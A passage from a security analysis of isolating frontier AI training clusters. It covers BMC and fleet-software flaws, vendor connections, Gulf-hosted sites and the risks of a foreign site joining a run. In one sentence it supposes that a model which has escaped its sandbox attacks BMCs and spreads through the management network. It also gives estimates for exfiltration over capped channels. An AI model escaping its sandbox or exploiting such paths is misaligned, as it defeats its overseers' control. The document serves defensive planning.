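El Capitan ran unclassified work before its move, which gave the vendor's engineers time to find early faults while they still had easy access. An AI company could likewise test a new cluster for some weeks before any protected weights arrive. At the $1.42 per GPU-hour that Patel and Nishball assume for an H100, delaying 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.4 million a day, or about $100 million a month. But much of that testing has to happen anyway, and the company could use the cluster for less sensitive models in the meantime.

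The laboratories are good evidence that an operator can repair tens of thousands of accelerators behind an air gap. It is less clear whether an AI company would accept the resulting delays, because the laboratories don't appear to publish how much working time they lose to failures, and they may tolerate delays that a company racing its competitors would not.

### The total cost and the hardest faults

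Hardware failures make isolation more expensive but not impossible. For a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s, the spare servers, resident technicians, and destroyed GPUs and drives would cost roughly $28 million to $75 million in total. That is 1 to 2.5 percent of the $3.1 billion the cluster would cost at Patel and Nishball's price of $250,000 per server, including networking and storage.

The estimate leaves out faults that stop the whole run and that on-site staff can't diagnose. Meta needed significant manual intervention three times in 54 days. Scaling that rate to 100,000 GPUs and 90 days gives about 30 cases, though three events are a very thin basis for a forecast. If each case stopped the run for an extra hour because the right expert couldn't log in, the company would lose about $4 million of computing time. If each stopped it for an extra day, the company would lose a month and more than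 $100 million. This is a strong reason to station a few of the best hardware and network engineers at the campus, or to give them secured terminals elsewhere that connect to the isolated network.

A second, smaller cluster of the same design outside the boundary would help with defects that affect many machines, such as the drive firmware bug. The manufacturer could examine that cluster freely because it would never have held protected weights. It would be less useful for silent data corruption, which triggers no alert. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. A fault confined to one server won't show up in the second cluster, so engineers have to find it inside the isolated site.

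## Management controllers and fleet software inside the cluster

Staff can fix many server faults remotely through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that can control the server even when the server is off. An operator could hardly run a large cluster without BMCs, but an intruder who takes one over has much the same power as a technician standing at the machine. If a company manages the BMCs at several sites from one place, the management software can also connect networks that the company meant to keep apart.

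### What a BMC can do

Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the main functions:

- Power: an administrator can switch the server on or off, or restart it.
- Firmware: the BMC can install new versions of the low-level software that starts the server, and change its settings.
- Console: an administrator can see the server's screen and use its keyboard and mouse from anywhere on the management network.
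- Sensors: the BMC reports temperatures, power draw and fan speeds.

A BMC runs its own firmware and has its own network address, as Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords* (2026) explains. It has to be independent of the server's operating system so that it can restart a server that has crashed. But this independence also means that security software in the operating system can't monitor the BMC. Nvidia warns that an intruder in a BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

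Operators need BMCs because a large cluster has too many machines to maintain by hand. If a technician needed ten minutes to install a firmware update on each of the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the work would take about 2,080 hours, or a year for one person. Through the BMCs, software can update hundreds of servers at once. It can also restart a failed server within minutes, which matters because a training run of that size may be interrupted dozens of times a day.

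### The out-of-band network and Redfish

BMCs usually have their own network, called an out-of-band management network, so engineers can still reach a server when the main network fails. Nvidia's *Data Center Architecture* includes a "Secure Management Network" for configuring and managing the whole data center, separate from the network that carries data between GPUs in different racks.

An Nvidia GB200 rack has 18 compute trays, which hold the GPUs, and nine switch trays, which connect them. Each switch tray has a baseboard management controller (BMC) with its own network port, according to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. Ethernet switches at the top of the rack connect the management network to the BMCs of the switch trays, the compute trays, and the BlueField-3 network cards inside the compute trays. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows a similar arrangement for the newer GB300.

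If each compute tray had one BlueField card, a rack would have 45 BMCs, and the 1,389 racks needed for 100,000 GPUs would have about 62,500. This count excludes the controllers in power shelves and cooling units, and a separate controller that manages the GPU hardware. All of these controllers are small computers with software that somebody has to keep up to date.

Most of this equipment can now use the same standard, Redfish, from the industry group DMTF. Management software sends a web request to a controller, for example to read a temperature or restart a server, and gets a reply in a fixed format. DMTF's *DSP0266*, the Redfish specification, says the standard began with servers and grew to cover most data center equipment. DMTF added power equipment in 2019 and liquid cooling in 2023, according to its *Redfish for Liquid Cooling Equipment* (2023).

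A common standard saves operators from writing separate software for every brand of pump and server. It also makes managing pumps and servers with one program tempting, but that would reconnect the building systems to the training cluster. Operators can keep the two apart by running two copies of the program on separate networks.

### Flaws in controllers and management software

Researchers and vendors disclosed several serious flaws in this equipment in 2025 and 2026. The severity scores in the table use a common scale from 0 to 10.

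| Flaw | Equipment | Severity | What an attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | BMCs with AMI MegaRAC firmware | 10.0 | Network access | Version 12.7 or 13.5 |
| CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198 | Supermicro server boards | 7.2 | BMC administrator rights | New firmware for each board |
| CVE-2025-12006, CVE-2025-12007 | Supermicro server boards | 7.2 | BMC administrator rights | Newer firmware, on some boards after an intermediate version |
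| CVE-2025-37164 | HPE OneView, up to version 10.20 | 10.0 | Network access | A later version |
| CVE-2026-20093 | Management controllers in Cisco servers | 9.8 | Network access | Cisco's update |
| CVE-2026-3821 | Supermicro BMCs | 8.8 | A valid account | New firmware |

AMI sells BMC firmware to many server makers, so one flaw can affect several brands. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* describes a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login remotely, and lists NetApp storage and server products as affected. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On June 25, CISA (2025) added it to a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave US civilian agencies three weeks to fix it. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

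Nvidia's security researchers also found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's firmware, wrote working attacks for nine of them, and reported the vulnerabilities to AMI so that it could issue fixes. In their tests, an attacker who controlled the BMC could take over the server's operating system without a user's password. The firmware lacked several standard protections against memory errors.

The Supermicro flaws are in the check that a BMC makes before it installs new firmware, which should reject anything without Supermicro's valid signature. Supermicro fixed a flaw in this check in January 2025, but Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that researchers at the security firm Binarly had found a way around the fix. They also found a related flaw in other boards. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists nearly 100 boards and modules affected by the related flaw, and Supermicro later fixed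 two more weaknesses of the same kind. The company said it knew of no malicious use of the bypass, the related flaw or the two later weaknesses.

A flaw that allows firmware tampering is useful even to an attacker who already has administrator rights, because the tampered firmware stays in place after the company changes its passwords and reinstalls the operating system. Someone who handled a server for a day before delivery could use such a flaw to keep access for years.

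The 2026 advisories show that the problem affects several suppliers. The Hacker News' *Cisco Patches 9.8 CVSS IMC and SSM Flaws* (2026) reports that the Cisco flaw let an attacker without an account change any user's password, including an administrator's. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) describes the newest Supermicro flaw, which could let an authorized user run code on the BMC. Nvidia's AI systems have also needed fixes. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* covers a severity 6.7 flaw in the controller that manages the GPU hardware in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) called for updates to Unified Fabric Manager, which manages a cluster's high-speed network. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists updates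 for the switch software in GB300 systems.

No AI company appears to have reported an intruder reaching a training cluster through its BMCs. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few companies monitor BMCs as closely as their servers.

To steal weights this way, an intruder would still have to get them off the servers and out of the building. *Security Architecture Overview* calls for accelerators that can block the server's access to their memory even when an intruder controls the server. It notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a protected mode of the server's processor for this. An intruder could also send the weights out over the management network. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for a BMC port, sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about four and a half hours. A cap on outgoing data therefore has to cover the management network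 too.

### One control system for several sites

Suppose a company trains a model in Wisconsin and Atlanta and manages both sites from an office in San Francisco. It has put two encryptors at each end of the training link, and nothing else can use that link. But its fleet software needs a connection to the out-of-band network at each site to restart servers. An intruder who takes over the fleet software can send valid commands to both sites without touching the training link. An intruder at one site might also break into the fleet software from there and use it to reach the other site.

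A flaw in HPE OneView illustrates the risk. Companies use OneView to install, monitor and manage HPE equipment from a single global dashboard, according to ITPro's *A critical HPE OneView flaw is being exploited in the wild*. The flaw let an attacker without an account run code on the OneView system, and on January 7, 2026, CISA listed it as exploited. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-37164* warns that companies often place management platforms deep inside their networks, with broad privileges and little monitoring, because they trust the platforms. It advises defenders to assume an intruder has already got in.

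The same problem can arise even if the company forbids links between its training sites, as the SL5 draft does for Weight Enclaves. If one console can reach the BMCs in two enclaves, it creates an indirect network path between them. The draft's cap on outgoing data would slow theft over that path, but it would not stop a command to install firmware or cut the power, which comes in from outside and may be only a few hundred bytes.

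Managing each site separately prevents one intrusion from affecting them all, but it doesn't necessarily make theft less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a management server has a 2 percent chance of being breached during a training run. If one central server manages four sites, there is a 2 percent chance that an intruder gets into all four. If each site has its own independent server, that chance is negligible, but the chance that an intruder gets into at least one site rises to nearly 8 percent. A thief needs only one site's copy of the weights, so local management reduces the risk of theft only if each local server is less than about a quarter as likely to be breached as the central one. That may well be the case, because a local server needs no outside connection, but the company loses this advantage if it gives every local server a remote connection for convenience.

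### Connections to vendors

Some management software sends data to its maker by design. Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service uses a program on each server to collect data about the server's GPUs and stream it to Nvidia's cloud. Customers can compare GPUs across all their data centers and get warnings about overheating, memory errors and other signs of failure. Nvidia also plans to use anonymous fault data from many customers to predict failures.

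The service can check that nobody has tampered with a GPU, which takes four steps:

1. The program asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key built into the chip.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia, which compares them with the values it expects for that version of the firmware.
4. Nvidia returns a pass or a fail, and the customer sees the result on a dashboard.

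Nvidia runs this check daily or on request, but only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

The service is optional, and Nvidia has published the program's source code. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia says the service contains no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor and can't change how a GPU works. The connection itself is still a risk because it starts on the same servers that hold the weights. An intruder who controls a server could try to send other data over it, so the operator would have to filter the connection and limit its speed.

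An isolated site can do without the service. According to TechSpot, Nvidia still offers a separate tool for local diagnostics, Data Center GPU Manager, though it has no central dashboard and usually needs custom work to connect to other systems. A company with gigawatt campuses can afford that work. It could also bring in Nvidia's expected firmware values on a drive and check its GPUs against them on site. Unless somebody brought in regular updates, it would miss the early warning from other customers' failures.

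License checks are a smaller problem. Some commercial software contacts a license server and may stop working if it gets no reply. Many vendors let customers run a license server on their own network or install a license file by hand. The company should confirm that one of these options is available before it buys the software, because a license that expires during an isolated run could stop the run.

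### Checking where chips are

Chips may also need to communicate with the outside because of a proposed US law. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported, to make smuggling them to China harder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report carried by the Office of Senator Banks in July, the Senate's annual defense bill would probably include the act, though much about the defense bill was still undecided.

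The most discussed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip can't be more than

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A reply within 4 milliseconds places the chip within 600 kilometers of the server. A smuggler could delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another device.

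The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without location checks the government has to choose between broad export limits, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and looser rules that permit large-scale smuggling. It also says the method protects privacy. But the method is a problem for an air-gapped site because each chip needs a two-way connection to an outside server. Although the messages are tiny, the equipment that carries them has to accept packets from outside the boundary.

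The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept regular audits at the site, or certificates from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Neither method needs a connection. An inspector could count chips inside a guarded building without breaking the air gap, but would need vetting.

The requirement would not apply to a campus in Wisconsin as long as its chips stayed in the United States. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published covers chips that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The amendment gives the government a year to introduce the requirement, while Legis1 reports a 180-day deadline in the House bill. Chip makers might still put the same feature in every chip they sell, to avoid making two versions. A domestic operator would then have to confirm that it could turn the feature off.

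### How much isolation delays patches

A company can manage an isolated site locally, but security fixes then take longer to arrive. The delays below are rough estimates:

| Measure | What it prevents | Added delay for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate management at each site | One intrusion spreading to every site | Hours, for staff at each site to install it |
| Signed firmware on checked media | Remote access by the vendor | One to three days |
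| Hardware root of trust | Firmware without a valid signature | None, or a few days if the company also tests and signs each version |
| One-way health reports | Commands from outside | None for a routine patch, possibly days if the vendor needs more data to find a fault |

A hardware root of trust is a part of the chip that checks firmware before the machine runs it. It is valuable at an isolated site, where a tampered update might arrive on a drive, but its protection depends on its design. On one Supermicro board, Ivanov found that the root of trust checked only the first stage of the BMC's startup, so altered code in a later stage could still run. The same board accepted older firmware with known flaws. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists protection against such downgrades for that product family, but adds that some features don't apply to every product. A root of trust also can't detect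 mistakes in genuine, correctly signed firmware, such as AMI's vulnerable versions.

One-way health reports need a cap on their volume, as readings from building equipment do. If each of 62,500 BMCs sent 50 readings of 4 bytes every minute, a thief who could use all of that capacity would need about eight weeks to send out an 8-terabit copy of a model. If the site reported only unusual readings, and these made up 1 percent of the total, the same theft would take 15 years. Staff inside the site can still keep and use all the readings.

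Together, the measures in the table might delay a patch by two days to a week, which seems acceptable given that CISA gave agencies three weeks to fix the AMI flaw. CISA didn't list the flaw as exploited until 106 days after its disclosure, so a site that started work at disclosure would probably have finished long before then. But it would have had to wait for its server maker to adapt AMI's fix to the maker's own boards.

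The training run may delay firmware updates longer than the air gap does. Many BMC updates can run while the server keeps working, but some firmware updates need a restart and a test. If each server is out of use for two and a half hours and the site has 29 spare servers to take over, it could update about 280 servers a day, and 12,500 servers would take 45 days. Stopping the whole run for four hours to update everything at once would cost around $570,000 at the H100 rental price assumed earlier. For a severe flaw, stopping the run is probably the better choice.

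An isolated site can sometimes wait longer than a connected one to patch its BMCs, since an attacker on the internet can't reach them. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* includes a screenshot of a MegaRAC login page that was open to the internet, which should never happen at a training site. But the air gap doesn't protect against attacks from inside, and many servers have an internal connection between the operating system and the BMC. Malware on a server, or a model that has escaped its sandbox, might attack the BMC through that connection, then move through the management network to other machines. Operators should therefore turn off the internal connection where they don't need it and stop BMCs from contacting one another.

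## Training sites in foreign host countries

A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights from a campus in Wisconsin has to break in remotely or recruit an employee. If the campus is in that service's own country, officials can arrive with a court order that the local police will enforce. American AI companies and their partners are building large data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, so they have to consider what a host government could do to a site it invited.

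### What a host government can do

Laws differ between countries, but governments commonly have these powers over a data center on their territory:

- They can enter it. Police usually need legal grounds for a search, but fire, labor and customs inspectors have routine reasons to visit.
- They can compel staff. Local employees have families in the country, foreign ones need visas, and some laws forbid people to reveal that they have received an order.
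- They can compel carriers. Telecom licenses often require help with interception, and international cables come ashore at a few landing stations where officials can reach the fiber.
- They can hold or open shipments. An isolated site needs spare parts, and customs officers could keep a crate to themselves for a day.
- They can cut off the power or take over the site, usually under emergency or national security laws.

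A remote attacker might achieve some of this by hacking a carrier or bribing a technician, but would risk exposure each time.

The best-known cases of host governments using their legal powers involve phones, cables and ordinary chips, not training clusters. In 2009, Etisalat, the UAE's state-controlled carrier, sent its BlackBerry customers an update that the phone's maker identified as surveillance software. In 2013, the Guardian reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the British agency GCHQ was copying traffic from transatlantic cables where they landed in Britain, with help from telecom companies. In 2025, the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. The same year, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports from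 Nexperia's Chinese plant.

Apart from China, these governments are all allies or partners of the United States. None of the cases shows that a friendly government would steal from an American AI company, and one that openly seized a cluster would probably lose its supply of American chips. But a government that copied traffic at a landing station or recruited a technician would face few consequences unless it were caught. Good relations with the host therefore protect a company well against open seizure but less well against quiet theft of its weights.

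### The Gulf projects and their purpose

The largest project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it for OpenAI with several American partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost at $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". None of the partners appears to have announced since then that this capacity is running.

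Stargate UAE is the first part of a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

Most public descriptions suggest that the campus is mainly for serving models. G42's announcement, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, mentions computing capacity and "low-latency inferencing for the wider region". The ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population. OpenAI described its vision more broadly as "building frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", as quoted in TechRadar's *Iran is threatening to bomb the $30 billion Stargate AI data center*. These descriptions don't rule out training, since the same chips can train and serve models. The full gigawatt would be enough for one of the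 largest current training runs, but the first 200 megawatts would be too little.

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, is at an earlier stage. It wants 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, but the $667 million covers only about 25 megawatts of chips, plus grid construction that could support up to 1 gigawatt. A separate program with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 GPUs. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that installation of the first 14 megawatts was to start at the end of 2026. The new capacity includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). These reports don't specify whether customers will train or serve models,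 but 84 megawatts could not support a frontier training run.

In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced plans for a data center of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia and for the use of xAI's Grok models across the kingdom. Also in 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, with 230 megawatts planned near Narvik, and Stargate UK, which it presented mainly as a way to serve customers who need its models to run on British soil.

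### Published security terms

The US government could attach security conditions to these projects because companies needed licenses to export advanced chips to the Gulf. It has published little about those conditions. The US Commerce Department described the 2025 agreement with the UAE as "meeting robust US security standards" but didn't list the standards. Some American officials thought the agreement lacked detailed security conditions for shipments of up to 500,000 chips a year, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

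At first, the main published safeguard was American control of the data centers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that only sites managed by approved American operators would be eligible for chips, although G42 would later get a fifth of them. In November 2025, the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* refers only to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In a 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favors the Gulf projects, asked the department to publish them. The memo estimates that a gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips, so each approval would cover roughly 70 megawatts.

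The United States has since moved the UAE to its most favorable export tier. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that approved firms, including G42 and OpenAI, no longer need individual licenses for advanced chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict* links the decision to the UAE's help in the Iran conflict. The US government may still impose conditions on those firms, but it can no longer review each shipment before it leaves.

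G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment includes access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation between systems, all based on American security standards. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the US State Department considered the environment operational by April 2026. G42 also intends to verify the location of each regulated chip and keep a cryptographic record of what the chip does.

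These controls are well suited to catching smuggled chips and unauthorized customers. They offer less protection against the UAE's own government, which helped develop the environment and whose national security adviser controls the company that runs it. They also complicate isolation. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes US official Jacob Helberg as saying the system would "track every token on their cluster". Sending those records outside the site would require another outgoing connection with a cap on its volume, and detailed records of a training run could themselves be worth stealing.

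### The case for building abroad

Developers look abroad mainly because they need power sooner than they can get it at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a series funded by Google.org, notes that some countries offer abundant energy, quick permits and large subsidies. In parts of the United States, a grid connection takes years, and some states are considering bans on new data centers.

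But Brookings points out that the United States is among the fastest countries at getting power to new data centers. Single US campuses should be large enough for a typical frontier run until at least 2028, so a developer has little need to train abroad before then.

A better argument is that serving models abroad frees power at home for training. If a company with 4 gigawatts uses a third of it for inference and moves half of that overseas, it gains about 670 megawatts for domestic training, and no unreleased weights have to leave the country. Customers also get faster answers from a nearby data center, and training doesn't benefit from being close to them.

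The Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds are another attraction, because they can pay for sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The UAE has also agreed to invest in American data centers. Brookings warns that a country could gain leverage over the United States by hosting clusters that are slow to replace, and loosely compares the risk to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. The host would in turn depend on the United States for new chips, spare parts and firmware, but its existing chips would keep working for years after a dispute, so it could hold out for a while.

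Supporters also see the projects as a way to win allies. The Middle East Institute's memo describes a "compute marathon" with China, in which the United States needs partners to build more computing capacity than it can build alone. It argues that good terms now will lead emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Winning allies is a good reason to sell chips and run models in the Gulf, but it doesn't require any company to train its most valuable model there.

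Brookings wants governments and companies to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It doesn't call for a ban on foreign sites. In later papers, it plans to estimate how likely each danger is.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three availability zones, or separate groups of data centers, in AWS's UAE region. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The strikes disrupted about 60 services,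 according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Some services were still disrupted in September.

AWS said the damage in Bahrain came from a drone strike close to the building, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes it to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

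In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE by name, saying they would destroy it if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The Guards' video mapped the site's location, which was not public at the time. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Help Net Security reports that the threatened strike did not take place.

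Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE would probably spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt project across several locations. They expected the first phase to continue with added protection, and officials were considering underground buildings, interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones.

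Spreading data centers across several sites protects them against missiles but makes them harder to isolate. If the UAE divided the remaining 4 gigawatts equally among eight sites, each would have 500 megawatts, at most half of what EPRI and Epoch AI expect a frontier training run to need in 2028. A company that wanted to do such a run there would have to connect several sites by fiber, probably through carriers in which the host government owns large stakes.

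An attack could also break the isolation of a site that survives it. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews might have to enter rooms normally open only to vetted staff, perhaps through a damaged wall. There is no sign that anyone stole data from AWS this way, but a company should prepare by encrypting all its drives and making sure it can erase the keys remotely. It would also need its own information about threats and damage. DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

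### Whether technical or legal protection would be enough

Encryption protects stored weights and traffic, and the company can keep the keys in its home country. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing, which some modern chips support, is designed to protect the decrypted weights too. A server in the company's home country sends the key only after a firmware check like the one Nvidia runs on its GPUs, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the site's administrators can't read.

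Confidential computing is a strong defense against a dishonest administrator, and the company can refuse to send new keys after a seizure. It is weaker against a government that can take the hardware apart. In 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a cheap device on the memory connection to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors and also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs. Such attacks need physical access, which a host government can get more easily than other attackers.

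Tamper protection could erase the encryption keys when someone opens a server, as it already does in small devices that store such keys. A training cluster is harder to protect because technicians keep opening it for repairs. At 20 hardware failures a day, they would open servers about 1,800 times in a 90-day run, and the sensors would have to distinguish each repair from an attack. Staff could switch the sensors off during repairs, but then a technician could also be forced to switch them off for an attack.

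A compound run by vetted Americans would make it much harder for the host country to recruit or compel the staff, but a commercial compound would still be subject to local law. Local police may not enter an embassy without permission, and some governments have agreed to extend similar protection to data. Estonia keeps backups of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without consent. A private company would probably need its own government to negotiate comparable terms. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let some data centers operate under a foreign country's law.

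Even full diplomatic protection has limits. In 1985, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the structure, much of which Soviet workers had built. G42 is building Stargate UAE, so American operators would have to very carefully inspect whatever they take over. Power, water and cables would also come from outside the compound. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, wants data centers secured as "sovereign assets", including their substations, cable routes, subsea links and vendors with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). This protection would help against Iran, but it would also put the host's security services at most of the points where traffic crosses the site's boundary.

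Banning the most sensitive weights from foreign sites avoids these problems, because the host can't steal weights that are never there. The ban would have to cover weights in use as well as in storage. If it covered only storage, a company could load the weights over the network into the chips' memory, and a government with access to the running machines could still get them. Foreign sites could still serve models that the company is willing to expose, run less sensitive experiments and prepare training data. Those uses cover most of the stated purposes of the Gulf projects, so a ban would limit the projects less than it might seem.

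### When a foreign site joins a domestic run

Distance alone would not prevent a site in Abu Dhabi from joining a run in Texas. The sites are about 13,000 kilometers apart, and light in a straight fiber would cover that in about 63 milliseconds. That delay would hardly matter with a method such as DiLoCo, which synchronizes only every 1,000 seconds in the earlier example. Average traffic of 4 gigabits per second is also a tiny share of what a modern subsea cable carries.

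Joining the training run changes what the host can steal. A site that only serves models receives a finished version that the company has chosen to send, while a site that trains a copy of the model receives the latest weights at every synchronization, which in this example would happen 7,776 times in 90 days. A host that gained access at any point would find weights less than 17 minutes behind the rest of the run. It would also find the training code, the site's share of the data and the optimizer's running averages, all useful for continuing the training.

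Using the foreign site only to generate reinforcement learning attempts would not avoid this, because the site would still need up-to-date weights. However, it would need less of the training code and would return only text.

The host could also alter the model, because the foreign site sends corrections back. If $M$ sites average their corrections and the host adds a change $\epsilon$ to one of them, the average becomes

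$$\Delta' = \Delta + \frac{\epsilon}{M}$$

With five sites, a fifth of any change made at the foreign site reaches every copy of the model, including those in the United States. The domestic sites could reject any correction that was unusual in size or direction, but an attacker could get around this by making small changes over thousands of exchanges. To catch that, the company would have to recompute some of the foreign site's work in the United States, which would leave less computing power for the run.

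The host or its enemies could also interrupt the run. Cable cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025 slowed traffic through the Middle East, including some on Microsoft's cloud. Such a cut would stop an ordinary synchronous run, but not one that used Decoupled DiLoCo.

As a rough comparison, suppose four equal American campuses each have a 3 percent chance of having the weights stolen, as in the earlier invented example, and a fifth campus of the same size abroad has a 20 percent chance. The fifth campus raises the chance of at least one theft from about 11 to 29 percent and shortens a 90-day run to 72 days, ignoring time lost to synchronization. If a theft would reduce the company's lead by 6.5 months, the added risk reduces it by about 1.2 months on average, twice the 0.6 months gained from the shorter run. The foreign campus would be worth including only if its chance of theft were below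 about 10 percent. The limit would be lower if the calculation included sabotage, missile strikes or a government that threatened to cut the power.
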